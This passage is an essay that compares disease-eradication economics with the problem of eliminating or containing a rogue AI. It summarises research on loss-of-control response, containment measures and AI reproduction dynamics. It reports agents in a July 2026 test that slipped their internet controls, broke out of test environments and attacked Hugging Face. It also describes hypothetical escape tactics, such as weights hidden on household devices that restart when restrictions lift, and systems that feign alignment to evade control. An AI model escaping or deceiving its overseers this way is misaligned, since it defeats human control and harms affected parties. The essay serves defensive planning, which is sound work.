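He is more hopeful about diseases that rich countries have eliminated but still vaccinate against. Those countries can stop vaccinating only when the poorest countries have eliminated the disease too, so they have a selfish reason to pay for the work there. They get no such return from paying for another country's control programme. This argument applies to smallpox and polio, but much less to malaria, because most rich countries no longer spend much to keep malaria out.

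### Why permanent high vaccination is seldom best

Countries that keep vaccinating nearly everyone against a disease that survives elsewhere bear a large cost with no end date. Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal Disease Eradication*, find that continuing this indefinitely is never the best policy for the world as a whole when eradication is feasible. The best policy is either a low rate of vaccination or eradication. Under some special conditions, it is either no vaccination or eradication.

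An infection with an R0 of 5, for example, dies out if more than 80 percent of people are immune. In a population with 4 million births a year, vaccinating 79 percent of newborns requires 3.16 million vaccinations every year forever. Vaccinating 81 percent requires 80,000 more a year, but only until the infection has died out, after which nobody needs vaccinating. Anyone willing to pay for 79 percent indefinitely should therefore be willing to pay for 81 percent for a while.

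A low rate can still be best if the disease is mild or the vaccine is expensive, because eradication may then cost more than it saves.

The argument depends on the last step being possible and not too expensive. The final 2 percent may live in remote villages or a war zone, or may refuse the vaccine, and reaching them can cost far more than reaching the same number of other people. Vaccination also has to stop afterwards. If countries keep vaccinating as a precaution, g is nearly as large as c and most of the saving disappears. The argument also assumes that success is certain and that the world has a single decision-maker, but eradication can fail because one country doesn't stop transmission.

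Malaria in the African savanna does not meet the first condition, because no one has a method that can reliably end transmission there. The best available policy may well be to maintain high coverage with nets, drugs and spraying indefinitely, even if that looks expensive compared with a campaign against a disease that could be eradicated.

### What smallpox eradication cost, and who paid

The intensified smallpox campaign cost about $298 million between 1967 and 1979. The countries that still had smallpox paid roughly $200 million of this, and international donors paid $98 million.

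Each year, smallpox had cost the world nearly five times as much as the entire eradication campaign did. Miller and colleagues estimated this yearly cost at $1,420 million, of which $1,070 million fell on developing countries, mostly through illness and early death. Industrialised countries bore the other $350 million, mainly because they vaccinated people against a disease they no longer had. In 1968 the United States gave 14.2 million vaccinations, after which more than 8,000 people needed medical care for complications and nine died, according to the Center for Global Development.

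At a discount rate of 3 percent, saving $1,420 million a year is worth about $47 billion, or 159 times the total cost. Counting only the donors' money as the cost gives the higher ratio that writers often quote, around 450 to 1. With a discount rate of 5 percent and a slightly lower estimate of the yearly burden, the ratio to total cost is about 90 to 1.

These figures are rough. They are extrapolated from estimates for India and the United States to the rest of the world, and two estimates of India's yearly gain are $150 million and $722 million. They also assume that smallpox would have stayed at its 1967 level indefinitely, although many countries were eliminating it anyway. Even if three-quarters of the burden would have disappeared without the campaign, eradication would have been worth nearly $12 billion. In that case, if failure had caused $1 billion of further losses, the attempt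 would have been worth making at any chance of success above about 10 percent.

The United States stood to gain enough from eradication to justify paying the whole international share itself. It saved about $150 million a year. Barrett values those savings at around $5 billion in total, 50 times what all the donors contributed. Yet the campaign was short of money throughout and nearly ran out. Barrett thinks the United States may have expected others to contribute because they would benefit too. The gains were also spread so thinly within each country that no group lobbied hard for them.

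### Polio and the danger of wavering

Polio is a harder test of the rule. Only about one infected child in 200 is paralysed, and most of the others show no clear sign of infection, so teams cannot trace the virus from patient to patient as they did with smallpox. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative planned to eradicate polio by 2000. Cases fell from about 1,000 a day in 1988 to fewer than four a day in 2003, but then the decline stalled, and some specialists suggested settling for control.

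Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens answered them in *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis* (2007), using a model of the Indian areas where polio was still circulating. They estimated what two kinds of control would involve over 20 years:

| Policy | Cost over 20 years, discounted | Children paralysed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine vaccination only | More than $3.5 billion | About 200,000 in low-income countries |
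| Enough vaccination to keep cases low | About $10 billion | About 1,500 |

Eradicating polio would lead to fewer cases than either control policy and cost less in the long run, even if finishing took several billion dollars more. Thompson said in the Harvard Gazette's *Eradicating polio better option than control* (2007) that cheap control with few cases is possible only if the world first pays to eradicate the disease.

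The model also showed how judging a campaign by its cost per case can undermine it. Under low-case control, about 30,000 children would be paralysed over 20 years. If preventing those cases costs an extra $3 billion, that is $100,000 per case, which is much less cost-effective than most other ways of improving children's health. A funder who looks only at that figure will cut vaccination. Unprotected children then accumulate until there is a large outbreak, and the funder has to increase vaccination again. In the model, this wavering led to more cases and higher total costs than a steady effort, and it did not eradicate polio.

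Events in India supported the argument for persistence. According to *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019*, there was considerable pessimism at the time about stopping polio there, but the modellers thought enough vaccination could stop it. India recorded its last case of wild polio in January 2011.

However, Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens found eradication better "as long as it is technically achievable", so their comparison can't guide a funder when success is doubtful. GPEI (2016) cites an estimate that the campaign yields net benefits of $40 to $50 billion between 1988 and 2035. This estimate has the same limitation, and the period it covers includes many years of costs and benefits that no decision can now change.

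### Other uses for the money

Critics also object that pursuing the last polio cases takes money and staff from deadlier diseases. In the early 2000s measles killed about 750,000 children a year, while polio paralysed fewer than 1,500. Miller and colleagues write that in some poor countries polio vaccinators visited children without also bringing measles vaccine, which would have saved many more lives. The polio campaign's missed deadlines and rising costs later made donors reluctant to support measles eradication, according to *Challenges to global measles eradication*.

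Polio cases are low partly because of the spending, so the low number cannot show that the spending was unnecessary. In *Polio eradication cheaper than control* (2007), Bruce Aylward, who directed WHO's work on polio, warned that failing to finish could leave up to four million children paralysed over 20 years. Some of the money would not have gone to measles, because members of Rotary, the service club, raised it specifically to end polio. Even so, vaccinators should not have visited villages with only one of the vaccines the children there needed.

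### Can polio vaccination ever stop?

The saving from polio eradication depends heavily on whether vaccination can end. Most poor countries have used the oral vaccine, which contains weakened live virus. It is cheap and easy to give, and the weakened virus can spread to other children and immunise them too. But occasionally the virus regains the ability to cause paralysis and starts outbreaks. The injected vaccine contains killed virus and cannot do this, but it is more expensive and harder to deliver.

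Countries therefore have to stop using the oral vaccine at some point, which leaves children unprotected against any virus still circulating. Early results from one WHO model put the chance of an outbreak within two years of stopping at more than 60 percent. The virus can also go unnoticed for years. In 2004 investigators found that wild polio had been spreading in Sudan for more than three years, although surveillance reports there had looked entirely satisfactory.

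WHO's vaccine advisers have since recommended that every country give at least two doses of the injected vaccine for at least ten years after the oral vaccine is withdrawn. *Polio endgame risks* points out that this would make eradication considerably more expensive than earlier studies assumed, and that the advisers did not consider the cost.

Miller and colleagues discuss a projection of worldwide polio spending from 2005 to 2020 that shows how small the saving could be. If low-income countries continued the oral vaccine, the world would spend $21.1 billion on vaccination and preparations for outbreaks. If they stopped all polio vaccination in 2011, the total would fall only to $20.4 billion, because richer countries would keep using the injected vaccine. If every country switched to the injected vaccine, the total would rise to $24.1 billion. On those figures, the main benefit of eradication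 for many years would be that children were no longer paralysed, and lower spending would come later, if at all.

### Polio in 2026

Recorded cases of wild polio rose from 12 in 2023 to 99 in 2024. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists 32 cases in Afghanistan and 13 in Pakistan over the twelve months to 28 July 2026. The rate was similar in 2025, when 38 cases had been reported by 22 October, according to Health Policy Watch's *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (2026). Outbreaks of poliovirus derived from the oral vaccine continue in other countries, including Ethiopia and South Sudan.

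GPEI now aims to end wild polio by 2027 and vaccine-derived polio by 2029. Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap* reports that it has raised its budget through 2029 from $4.8 billion to $6.9 billion. Meanwhile, the United States and other donors have been cutting back. In October 2025 GPEI was still $1.7 billion short (GPEI, 2025), and Arab News' *Ending polio still possible as funding cut by 30 percent* (2025) describes how it planned to manage with 30 percent less money in 2026. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens had warned against this kind of cut.

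Money is only part of the difficulty in the two remaining countries. Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’* reports that the campaign's independent monitoring board wants health ministers from the region to take over responsibility for stopping the virus there. The board's chair, Liam Donaldson, thinks this could weaken the belief that polio eradication is a Western priority, a belief that has fed boycotts and attacks on polio workers and the police who guard them.

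On balance, the rule still favours continuing. A budget of $6.9 billion for 2022 to 2029 is about $860 million a year. Keeping cases low without eradication would have cost at least $500 million a year by the 2007 estimate, before inflation. The two figures cover different activities, so the comparison is crude, but it suggests that K is fairly small if the alternative is serious control. Cheap control would save more money, but many more children would eventually be paralysed. Another decade with 40 or 50 cases a year would make continuing much harder to justify, because it would be strong evidence that p is low.

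### Guinea worm in dogs

Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch by drinking contaminated water, shows another way p can fall late in a campaign. People can prevent infection by filtering their water, and cases fell by 99 percent between 1986 and 2004. Around then, Miller and colleagues wrote that eradication seemed within reach. In 2012, health workers in Chad recognised that many dogs were infected. In some later years they found more than 1,000 infected dogs, while only a few dozen people worldwide had the disease.

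The campaign had to start paying people to report infected dogs and tie them up, and it could no longer measure progress by human cases alone. None of this was in the original estimate of K. The people trying to eradicate yellow fever had also found an unexpected animal reservoir in the 1930s, so planners have reason to lower p to allow for hidden reservoirs even when they know of none.

Eradicating Guinea worm also brings little benefit to rich donors, since the disease never threatened them. Miller and colleagues found only one published cost-benefit study. It concluded that eliminating the disease in Sudan, where it was expected to persist longest, would pay for itself only if it took less than five years. The study left out the benefit to every other country that could then stop watching for the worm.

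### Should the world try to eradicate malaria again?

In 2019 WHO's malaria advisory group, after a three-year review, declined to set a date for eradication. A few weeks later, a commission of 41 specialists convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that the world could eradicate malaria by 2050. The commission called for about $2 billion a year on top of the $4.3 billion then being spent, better management of national programmes, and faster development of new tools.

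Both groups wanted eradication eventually, and WHO's advisers found no biological or environmental barrier that made it impossible. But the advisers calculated that even in their most optimistic scenarios, existing tools would leave 11 million cases a year in Africa in 2050, according to The Guardian's *'Malaria will not be eradicated in near future', warns WHO*. They therefore thought it impossible to name a date, draw up a reliable plan or estimate the price. Pedro Alonso, who directed WHO's malaria programme, said that bed nets and the new vaccine were each only about 40 percent effective, whereas the smallpox vaccine had been highly effective.

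The possible gain from eradication is large enough to justify an attempt. If each death counts as a loss of $100,000, which is low by the standards of rich countries, c + d comes to about $65 billion a year at 2024 levels of spending and deaths. At a discount rate of 5 percent, ending that loss from 2050 onwards is worth about $400 billion today, and spending an extra $2 billion a year until then costs about $28 billion today. If failure caused a further loss of $100 billion, the attempt would need about a 25 percent chance of success to break even.

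WHO's advisers could accept all of this and still refuse to set a date, because their projection implies that the chance of eradicating malaria with existing tools is close to zero. The extra $2 billion a year would also save many lives if governments spent it on nets and drugs without promising eradication, so those lives shouldn't be counted as a benefit of the eradication goal.

The commission and WHO's advisers disagreed mainly about the effect of setting a deadline. The commission thought a deadline would attract money and attention, and so raise p, the chance of success. It also saw control as unstable, because mosquitoes and parasites keep becoming resistant, which makes c and d rise over time. WHO's advisers feared that a deadline would raise L, because missing another goal would discourage funders and researchers, as happened after 1969.

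Research is an alternative to choosing immediately. In the numerical example, an attempt with a 40 percent chance of success loses 36 on average, so it should not go ahead. Suppose five years of research, at a cost of 1 a year, could raise the chance to 80 percent. The later attempt would gain 48 on average, which is worth about 38 today. If the research had only a 50 percent chance of working, the plan would still be worth about 14 after subtracting the cost of the research. Waiting is a poor choice only if the disease becomes harder to eradicate in the meantime, which is a real danger with malaria because of resistance.

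Malaria cases have risen since 2019 and funding has fallen well short of WHO's plan, which supports the advisers' caution. In 2024 the health ministers of 11 African countries with most of the world's malaria deaths met in Yaoundé and promised to work towards ending deaths from the disease, a goal that control could in principle achieve.

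## What eliminating or containing a rogue AI would involve

People facing a rogue AI would similarly have to choose between destroying every copy and limiting what the surviving copies can do. Nobody has had to make this choice yet, so the evidence comes from researchers' plans, a crisis exercise and incidents with less dangerous software.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out one such plan. It defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition comes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

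An AI agent that breaks its instructions does not meet this definition if its operator can easily switch it off. Accidents can meet it, for example when many AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise. A rogue AI is a harder case, because the system works against the people trying to regain control.

### Running copies, stored weights and text files

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. A computer runs the model by loading the weights into memory. Switching the computer off ends that running copy, but the weights remain on the disk, and anyone with suitable hardware can start the model again.

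A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about one terabyte. Sending that much data takes more than nine days over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, but only about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed between data centres. The file's size therefore hinders copying to household computers more than copying to other data centres.

Some AI agents have no weights of their own. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, runs agents that consist of a few text files describing their personality, instructions and memories. The program sends requests to a language model, usually on an AI company's servers, and acts on the replies. The files that distinguish one agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes, so copying them takes a fraction of a second.

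| What survives | What it needs in order to act | What stops it | What people could overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running copy | Powerful computers and electricity | Ending the program or cutting the power | Copies on computers that nobody has checked |
| Stored weights | Suitable hardware, and a person or program to start them | Deleting every file | Backups and disks that are switched off |
| An agent made of text files | A server, and access to a capable model | Shutting down the server or refusing access to models | Duplicate files, and other models that would work as well |

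To eliminate a rogue AI, people would have to deal with its running copies, its stored weights, and any agent saved as text files. Cutting a building's power stops every copy running there but leaves the stored weights intact. Destroying one company's weights does not remove an agent saved as text files if it can use another company's model.

Some copies would also belong to people who had done nothing wrong. If the rogue system used the same weights as a commercial product, destroying every copy would mean withdrawing the product. If the developer had published the weights, thousands of people might have downloaded them lawfully, and nobody would have a complete list of who had them.

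The more copies of a rogue AI there are, the harder it is to find them all. Suppose investigators have a 99 percent chance of finding any given copy, and that these chances are independent. With 10 copies, they have a 90 percent chance of finding them all. With 100 copies, the chance is 37 percent. With 1,000, they would almost certainly miss some, and would miss ten on average. A single stored copy could be enough for the AI to start again, so elimination is much more likely to succeed if people discover the system before it has spread widely.

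### Containment first, then neutralisation

Gruetzemacher divides the response into two steps. In the first, containment, people cut off five things the system depends on: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. He thinks that an advanced system would need all five to function worldwide, but that it might survive in one region with only some of them.

That list fits a system that has to maintain itself without human help. A rogue AI that acted only through computers could probably operate for years without its own robots and factories, until the hardware wore out. The useful targets against such a system would be data centres, networks and power.

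Containment stops the AI from operating freely, though the AI may survive. The second step, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation, is to remove the remaining danger before anyone lifts the restrictions. If people reconnect the networks while copies remain, the threat could return at almost its former size. A hostile system might have stored copies in advance for this purpose. It might also deceive the people trying to remove it, or persuade them to stop, and it could learn from its first failure.

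For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices fall too quickly. People can reset them once they have found and fixed the fault. Against a hostile system, he recommends increasingly severe measures, with more senior officials authorising each successive step. Each measure stays in place until people verify that the threat is gone.

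Gruetzemacher describes only one method of neutralisation as certain to work, which is to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely. A country might restore its electricity, for example, but keep its networks disconnected. The rogue AI would probably stay hidden, and with no sign of danger, people would be tempted to reconnect everything. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give them nearly complete confidence that the threat was over. He doubts that anyone would accept such costs unless the incident had already come close to destroying humanity.

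Permanently disconnecting the machines would contain a rogue AI but not eliminate it, since copies could survive on them. Gruetzemacher thinks society could begin to recover with containment alone, although recovery would be much easier if the AI were gone.

### How severe the measures could become

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes according to the measures they justify. Against a hostile system, the classes look like this:

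| Class | Measures | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it; at most, disrupting one data centre | Mostly local |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres, dividing or disconnecting networks, disabling robots | Serious economic damage and possible failures of supply chains |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of power and production across wide areas | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people |

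Whether a rogue AI can be eliminated or only contained depends on how capable it is and how deeply it has become embedded in infrastructure. The best opportunity to eliminate a capable system is just after it escapes, while it still relies on a few identifiable computers. A large population of less capable agents could be harder to remove, because they would be copying themselves across cloud servers and household devices.

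Class 1 measures also assume that the authorities can reach the equipment the AI depends on. Closing the major data centres would do little if the AI had already moved to equipment the authorities did not control.

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measures would. That rule could make people wait too long, because the reason to act is to prevent future harm. Suppose a Class 1 shutdown would do 100 units of damage, and the AI has done 10 so far. If the AI has a 30 percent chance of going on to do 1,000 units of damage, and the shutdown would reduce that chance to 10 percent, the shutdown would prevent 200 units on average, so it is already worth doing. If it would reduce the chance only to 25 percent, it would prevent 50 units on average and do more harm than good.

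In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

Gruetzemacher's plan leaves out detection and verification, as he acknowledges, and this is its largest gap. He wants very high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown but accepts that people may not be able to reach it quickly. Verification matters even more at the end of an incident, because engineers can check whether a network is disconnected but have no comparable test for whether the last copy of the AI is gone.

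Gruetzemacher puts much of his hope in preparation. Robots could require regular authorisation from human-controlled equipment that their software could not override. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass through a computer. Food reserves and backup power would make a severe shutdown less deadly, so officials would be more willing to order one. These measures would also help in other disasters. He admits that each needs far more technical detail and that he does not know which organisation could manage the whole effort.

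### Three global measures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI were spreading around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examines an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools.

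A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics over a large area. At full strength the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse could therefore wreck much of the power grid but leave many of the target computers working.

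Each detonation also strongly affects only a fairly small area, about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for the start of a war and retaliate. Even if they did not, the detonations would destroy electricity and communications that people needed to fight the AI. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to data centres would probably be better where people know which ones to target.

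An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and to stop its copies from coordinating. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer considers three ways of disrupting it:

| Target | What people would need | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The system that routes traffic between networks | Control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the United States | A capable AI might find routes through smaller or private networks |
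| The system that translates website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run its central servers, 9 of them based in the United States | Stored records would keep many names working for about a day, and software can use the numerical addresses directly |
| Physical connections | Thousands of people disconnecting cables at hundreds of sites | Private cables, satellites and connections within countries would remain |

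People could slow an AI down by disconnecting only part of the internet. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would disrupt most internet traffic. But hospitals, banks, traffic control, and water and power operators also use the internet, as would the people responding to the emergency. A shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it, so responders would still have to search for remaining copies, and they would have to organise that search without the internet.

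Vermeer also discusses two kinds of AI tool, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin" would multiply on computers and use up the capacity the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI on infected systems and remove it. Both would have to break into other people's computers on a huge scale, and either could become a second emergency if people lost control of it.

An AI used to hunt a rogue AI has to be capable enough to defeat it, yet constrained enough to remain under human control. Vermeer thinks these requirements may conflict. The hunter could have a large advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find computing power wherever it could. Gruetzemacher considers such tools more useful for neutralisation than for containment, since they do not immediately cut off anything the rogue AI depends on.

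Vermeer finds AI tools somewhat more promising than the other two options but highly speculative, and concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis, and above all preventing one. His reasoning is persuasive for the case he chose, but it does not show that containment would fail against a weaker system or one that had not yet spread, because he deliberately excluded local measures such as cutting power to data centres. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and draws on it in his own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

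### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND has also studied how American officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

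In the first part, the participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter China from acting elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to secure networks before the AI spread further. They thought the United States could not realistically do both, so a wrong guess could have ruined the best chance of containment.

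They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to shut down only those. The government would have needed help from the companies that built and operated the systems, some of which were foreign.

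In the second part, participants in every run wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using an electromagnetic pulse. They also asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure and a private channel to the Chinese government. In one run, participants pointed out that ordinary communications were unsafe for coordination because the AI had probably compromised them. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible at that stage.

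That pessimism partly reflects the scenario, in which the agents had already spread worldwide before anyone identified them. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would need to know than of whether containment would work. Its most useful finding is that people might waste the first week, when there would be the fewest copies to find, trying to work out who had attacked them.

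### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 showed how hard detection can be. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

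Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Its models had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took until 20 July to work out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, the digital keys that give access to a system. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, so it had begun containing the agents before OpenAI knew what they had done.

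It took even longer to learn how many agents were involved. Early accounts suggested one or two. In August the research institute METR found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

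Investigators also had to look beyond the two companies. The agents had used publicly exposed credentials belonging to other organisations, which OpenAI identified during its response, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The security company CrowdStrike helped check what the models had done in OpenAI's network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere (OpenAI's first announcement of 21 July lists CrowdStrike as an outside adviser).

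OpenAI asked the independent reviewers, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of earlier warning signs therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

The incident probably was not a loss of control in the strict sense. The agents were part of OpenAI's own tests, so the company could stop them by ending the tests, without shutting down anyone else's infrastructure. In May, Gruetzemacher had said that Class 1 measures would not be justified in a similar hypothetical case, where an agent attacks outside computers from a data centre until people detect and terminate it. Ending the tests would not have been enough if the agents had first placed working copies of themselves outside the company.

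### Agents that copy themselves

Agents like OpenClaw could spread outside any one company much more easily than a system that had to copy its weights. They would be more likely to behave like computer viruses than like a rogue AI capable of threatening humanity. They might run frauds, send spam and use up other people's computing power. But removing them could still be difficult, and would test some of the methods people would need against a more dangerous AI.

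Such an agent needs a server, a model and usually some money, which gives several companies a chance to intervene:

| Who could act | How | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies | Shut down the server | A small agent looks much like any other web application |
| Model providers | Detect and refuse its requests | The agent may be able to use another provider or a freely available model |
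| Payment companies | Freeze its accounts | Cryptocurrency is harder to block |
| Security specialists | Exploit flaws in the agent's software | Developers may repair the flaws |
| Internet companies | Filter its traffic | Filters can miss it or block legitimate users |

Model providers may now be in the strongest position to act against a rogue AI. Long-running agents work best with the most capable models, and only a few companies offer those. This advantage will shrink as freely available models improve, because anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without a company's permission.

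Each of these companies can reduce the harm without finding every agent. But if agents make slightly different copies of themselves, the ones people fail to remove will produce the next copies. Weak enforcement could therefore select for agents that are harder to remove, much as DDT selected for resistant mosquitoes. The companies would do better to agree on a joint response while there are few agents to find than to add one countermeasure at a time.

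### The return of Emotet

Police have already tried to eliminate malicious software that had spread around the world. Emotet was a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal data and install other malware. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its servers and used them to send the infected computers an update set to remove the malware on 25 April.

By November 2021, Emotet's operators had rebuilt the network using a second one, TrickBot, which still had access to many infected computers and could install Emotet on them. The police had cleaned a very large number of machines, but they had not caught everyone who had the code or removed every means of distributing it.

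The operation was still worthwhile, since it kept Emotet inactive for almost ten months. The case also suggests that authorities should plan for a second operation from the start and keep looking for new infections after the first succeeds.

A rogue AI with no human allies might be easier to keep down than Emotet, because nobody would be trying to rebuild it. It might also be much harder, if a single surviving copy could do the rebuilding itself. The police could look for Emotet's operators and arrest them, but with an AI acting alone they would have only the copies to look for.

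## Which lessons of the two campaigns apply to a rogue AI

A rogue AI could be more like smallpox or more like malaria, depending on how it spread and how much of it people could find.

Researchers have compared AI systems with evolving organisms, and the risks of AI with biological risks in general. Parallels with the smallpox and malaria campaigns in particular are mostly inferences from their history, and no rogue AI has put them to the test. Seven conditions did most to decide how the campaigns ended:

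| Condition | Smallpox | Malaria | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can stop the spread | Yes, everywhere | In many countries, but not in the African savanna | Perhaps, if copies need scarce hardware |
| Cases are visible | Nearly all had a rash | Many carriers felt well | Only copies that do something noticeable |
| No hidden reservoir | None outside laboratories | Carriers, and dormant parasites in the liver | Stored copies could last for years |
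| The target does not adapt | It never escaped the vaccine | Mosquitoes and parasites became resistant | It could adapt by planning as well as by selection |
| No country keeps it alive | All infected countries eventually took part | It could return from any neighbour | A country or company might profit from keeping it |
| People can prove it is gone | Two years of searching sufficed | Much harder, because of hidden infections | Nobody has a test |
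| Society can bear the measures | Yes, and most of them could end | Donors and governments tired of them | Depends on how severe they are |

### Removing copies faster than they appear

For a rogue AI, the effective reproduction number is the average number of new working copies that each copy makes before responders remove it. Suppose each copy makes another every ten days. If responders remove a copy after five days on average, the number is 0.5 and the population shrinks, but if they take 20 days, the number is 2 and the population grows.

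Smallpox teams usually had about two weeks between one case and the next. An AI that copied itself every hour would leave responders less than an hour, so investigators who traced one copy at a time could not keep up. They would do better to reduce the number of places where a copy could run.

That might work against a large model that needs specialised chips, because most of those chips are in data centres whose owners can check what is running. Small agents that can use any server and several different models would be more like malaria in the savanna, where spraying cut transmission by about 90 percent, which was not nearly enough to end it. If each agent would otherwise make 1,000 copies, blocking 99 percent of them still leaves ten, so the number of agents would keep growing.

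This condition could change in either direction. As models become more efficient and household computers faster, a system that now needs a data centre may be able to run almost anywhere. But chips wear out, and governments could require controls on the ones that replace them.

*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a rogue AI population can persist even with a reproduction number below 1 if new copies keep arriving from another source. If each copy leaves 0.5 successors on average and a careless company lets 100 more escape in every round, the population settles at 200 instead of dying out. Countries that have eliminated malaria have a similar problem, because infected travellers keep bringing in new cases.

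### Copies that nobody can see

A working copy of a rogue AI uses electricity, computing time and network connections, and it may do obvious damage, but these signs do not identify it the way a rash identified smallpox. Hugging Face noticed the attack of July 2026, but OpenAI took days to work out that its own agents were responsible. A copy that paid its bills and attacked nobody would look like an ordinary customer.

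A rogue AI might also behave differently when people are watching. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a model of natural selection among AI systems under human control. Some types give up some fitness to appear aligned with human wishes, and others do so to replicate outside the channels people control. Both avoid the penalties of human control, so control can favour them if they lose little enough fitness. This is only a model, but smallpox teams never faced the problem it describes, because patients could not choose to have no rash.

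Stored copies of a rogue AI would be like a hidden reservoir of a disease. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that divides its weights among many household devices before people contain it. A small program on those devices monitors the news and restarts the AI when people are lifting their restrictions. The AI might then run very slowly, but it would have more information about how people respond.

A malaria programme can outlast the dormant parasites of *P. vivax*, but a stored copy of a rogue AI can last indefinitely, because automatic backups may copy the file before the disk that holds it fails.

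People could make this reservoir of stored copies much less dangerous without finding it. If the AI can run only on hardware that people control, a stored copy is harmless as long as they keep that control. They would then have to guard the few thousand buildings that house the hardware instead of searching billions of devices.

### A target that adapts

In an April 2026 paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of AI systems will select most strongly for traits that help them escape control, just as antibiotics and pesticides select for resistance. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they also expect AI systems to evolve faster than organisms, because an AI system could pass on what it had learned and design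 improvements in its successors without waiting for useful mutations.

Suppose a countermeasure removes 90 percent of ordinary agents in each round but only 50 percent of an evasive kind. The evasive agents survive five times as often, so if both kinds copy themselves at the same rate, one evasive agent among 10,000 becomes the majority after six rounds. If a round lasts a day, that takes six days, whereas the mosquitoes in the earlier example needed 13 generations, or about a year.

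This requires copies that differ from one another. If every copy of a large model has identical weights, a method that recognises one can recognise them all. But a system could change its plans or instructions without changing its weights, so identical weights are only partly reassuring.

Kennedy and Read argue that vaccines keep working because they act early and on many targets, which suggests how to slow a rogue AI's adaptation. Responders could act while there are few copies, and cut off servers, access to models and money at the same time. If one copy in 1,000 could evade each measure, and each evasion required a separate change, only one in a billion could evade all three. But a capable AI might find a single way around all of them, such as a human accomplice who supplies the server, the model and the money.

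### One country or company that will not cooperate

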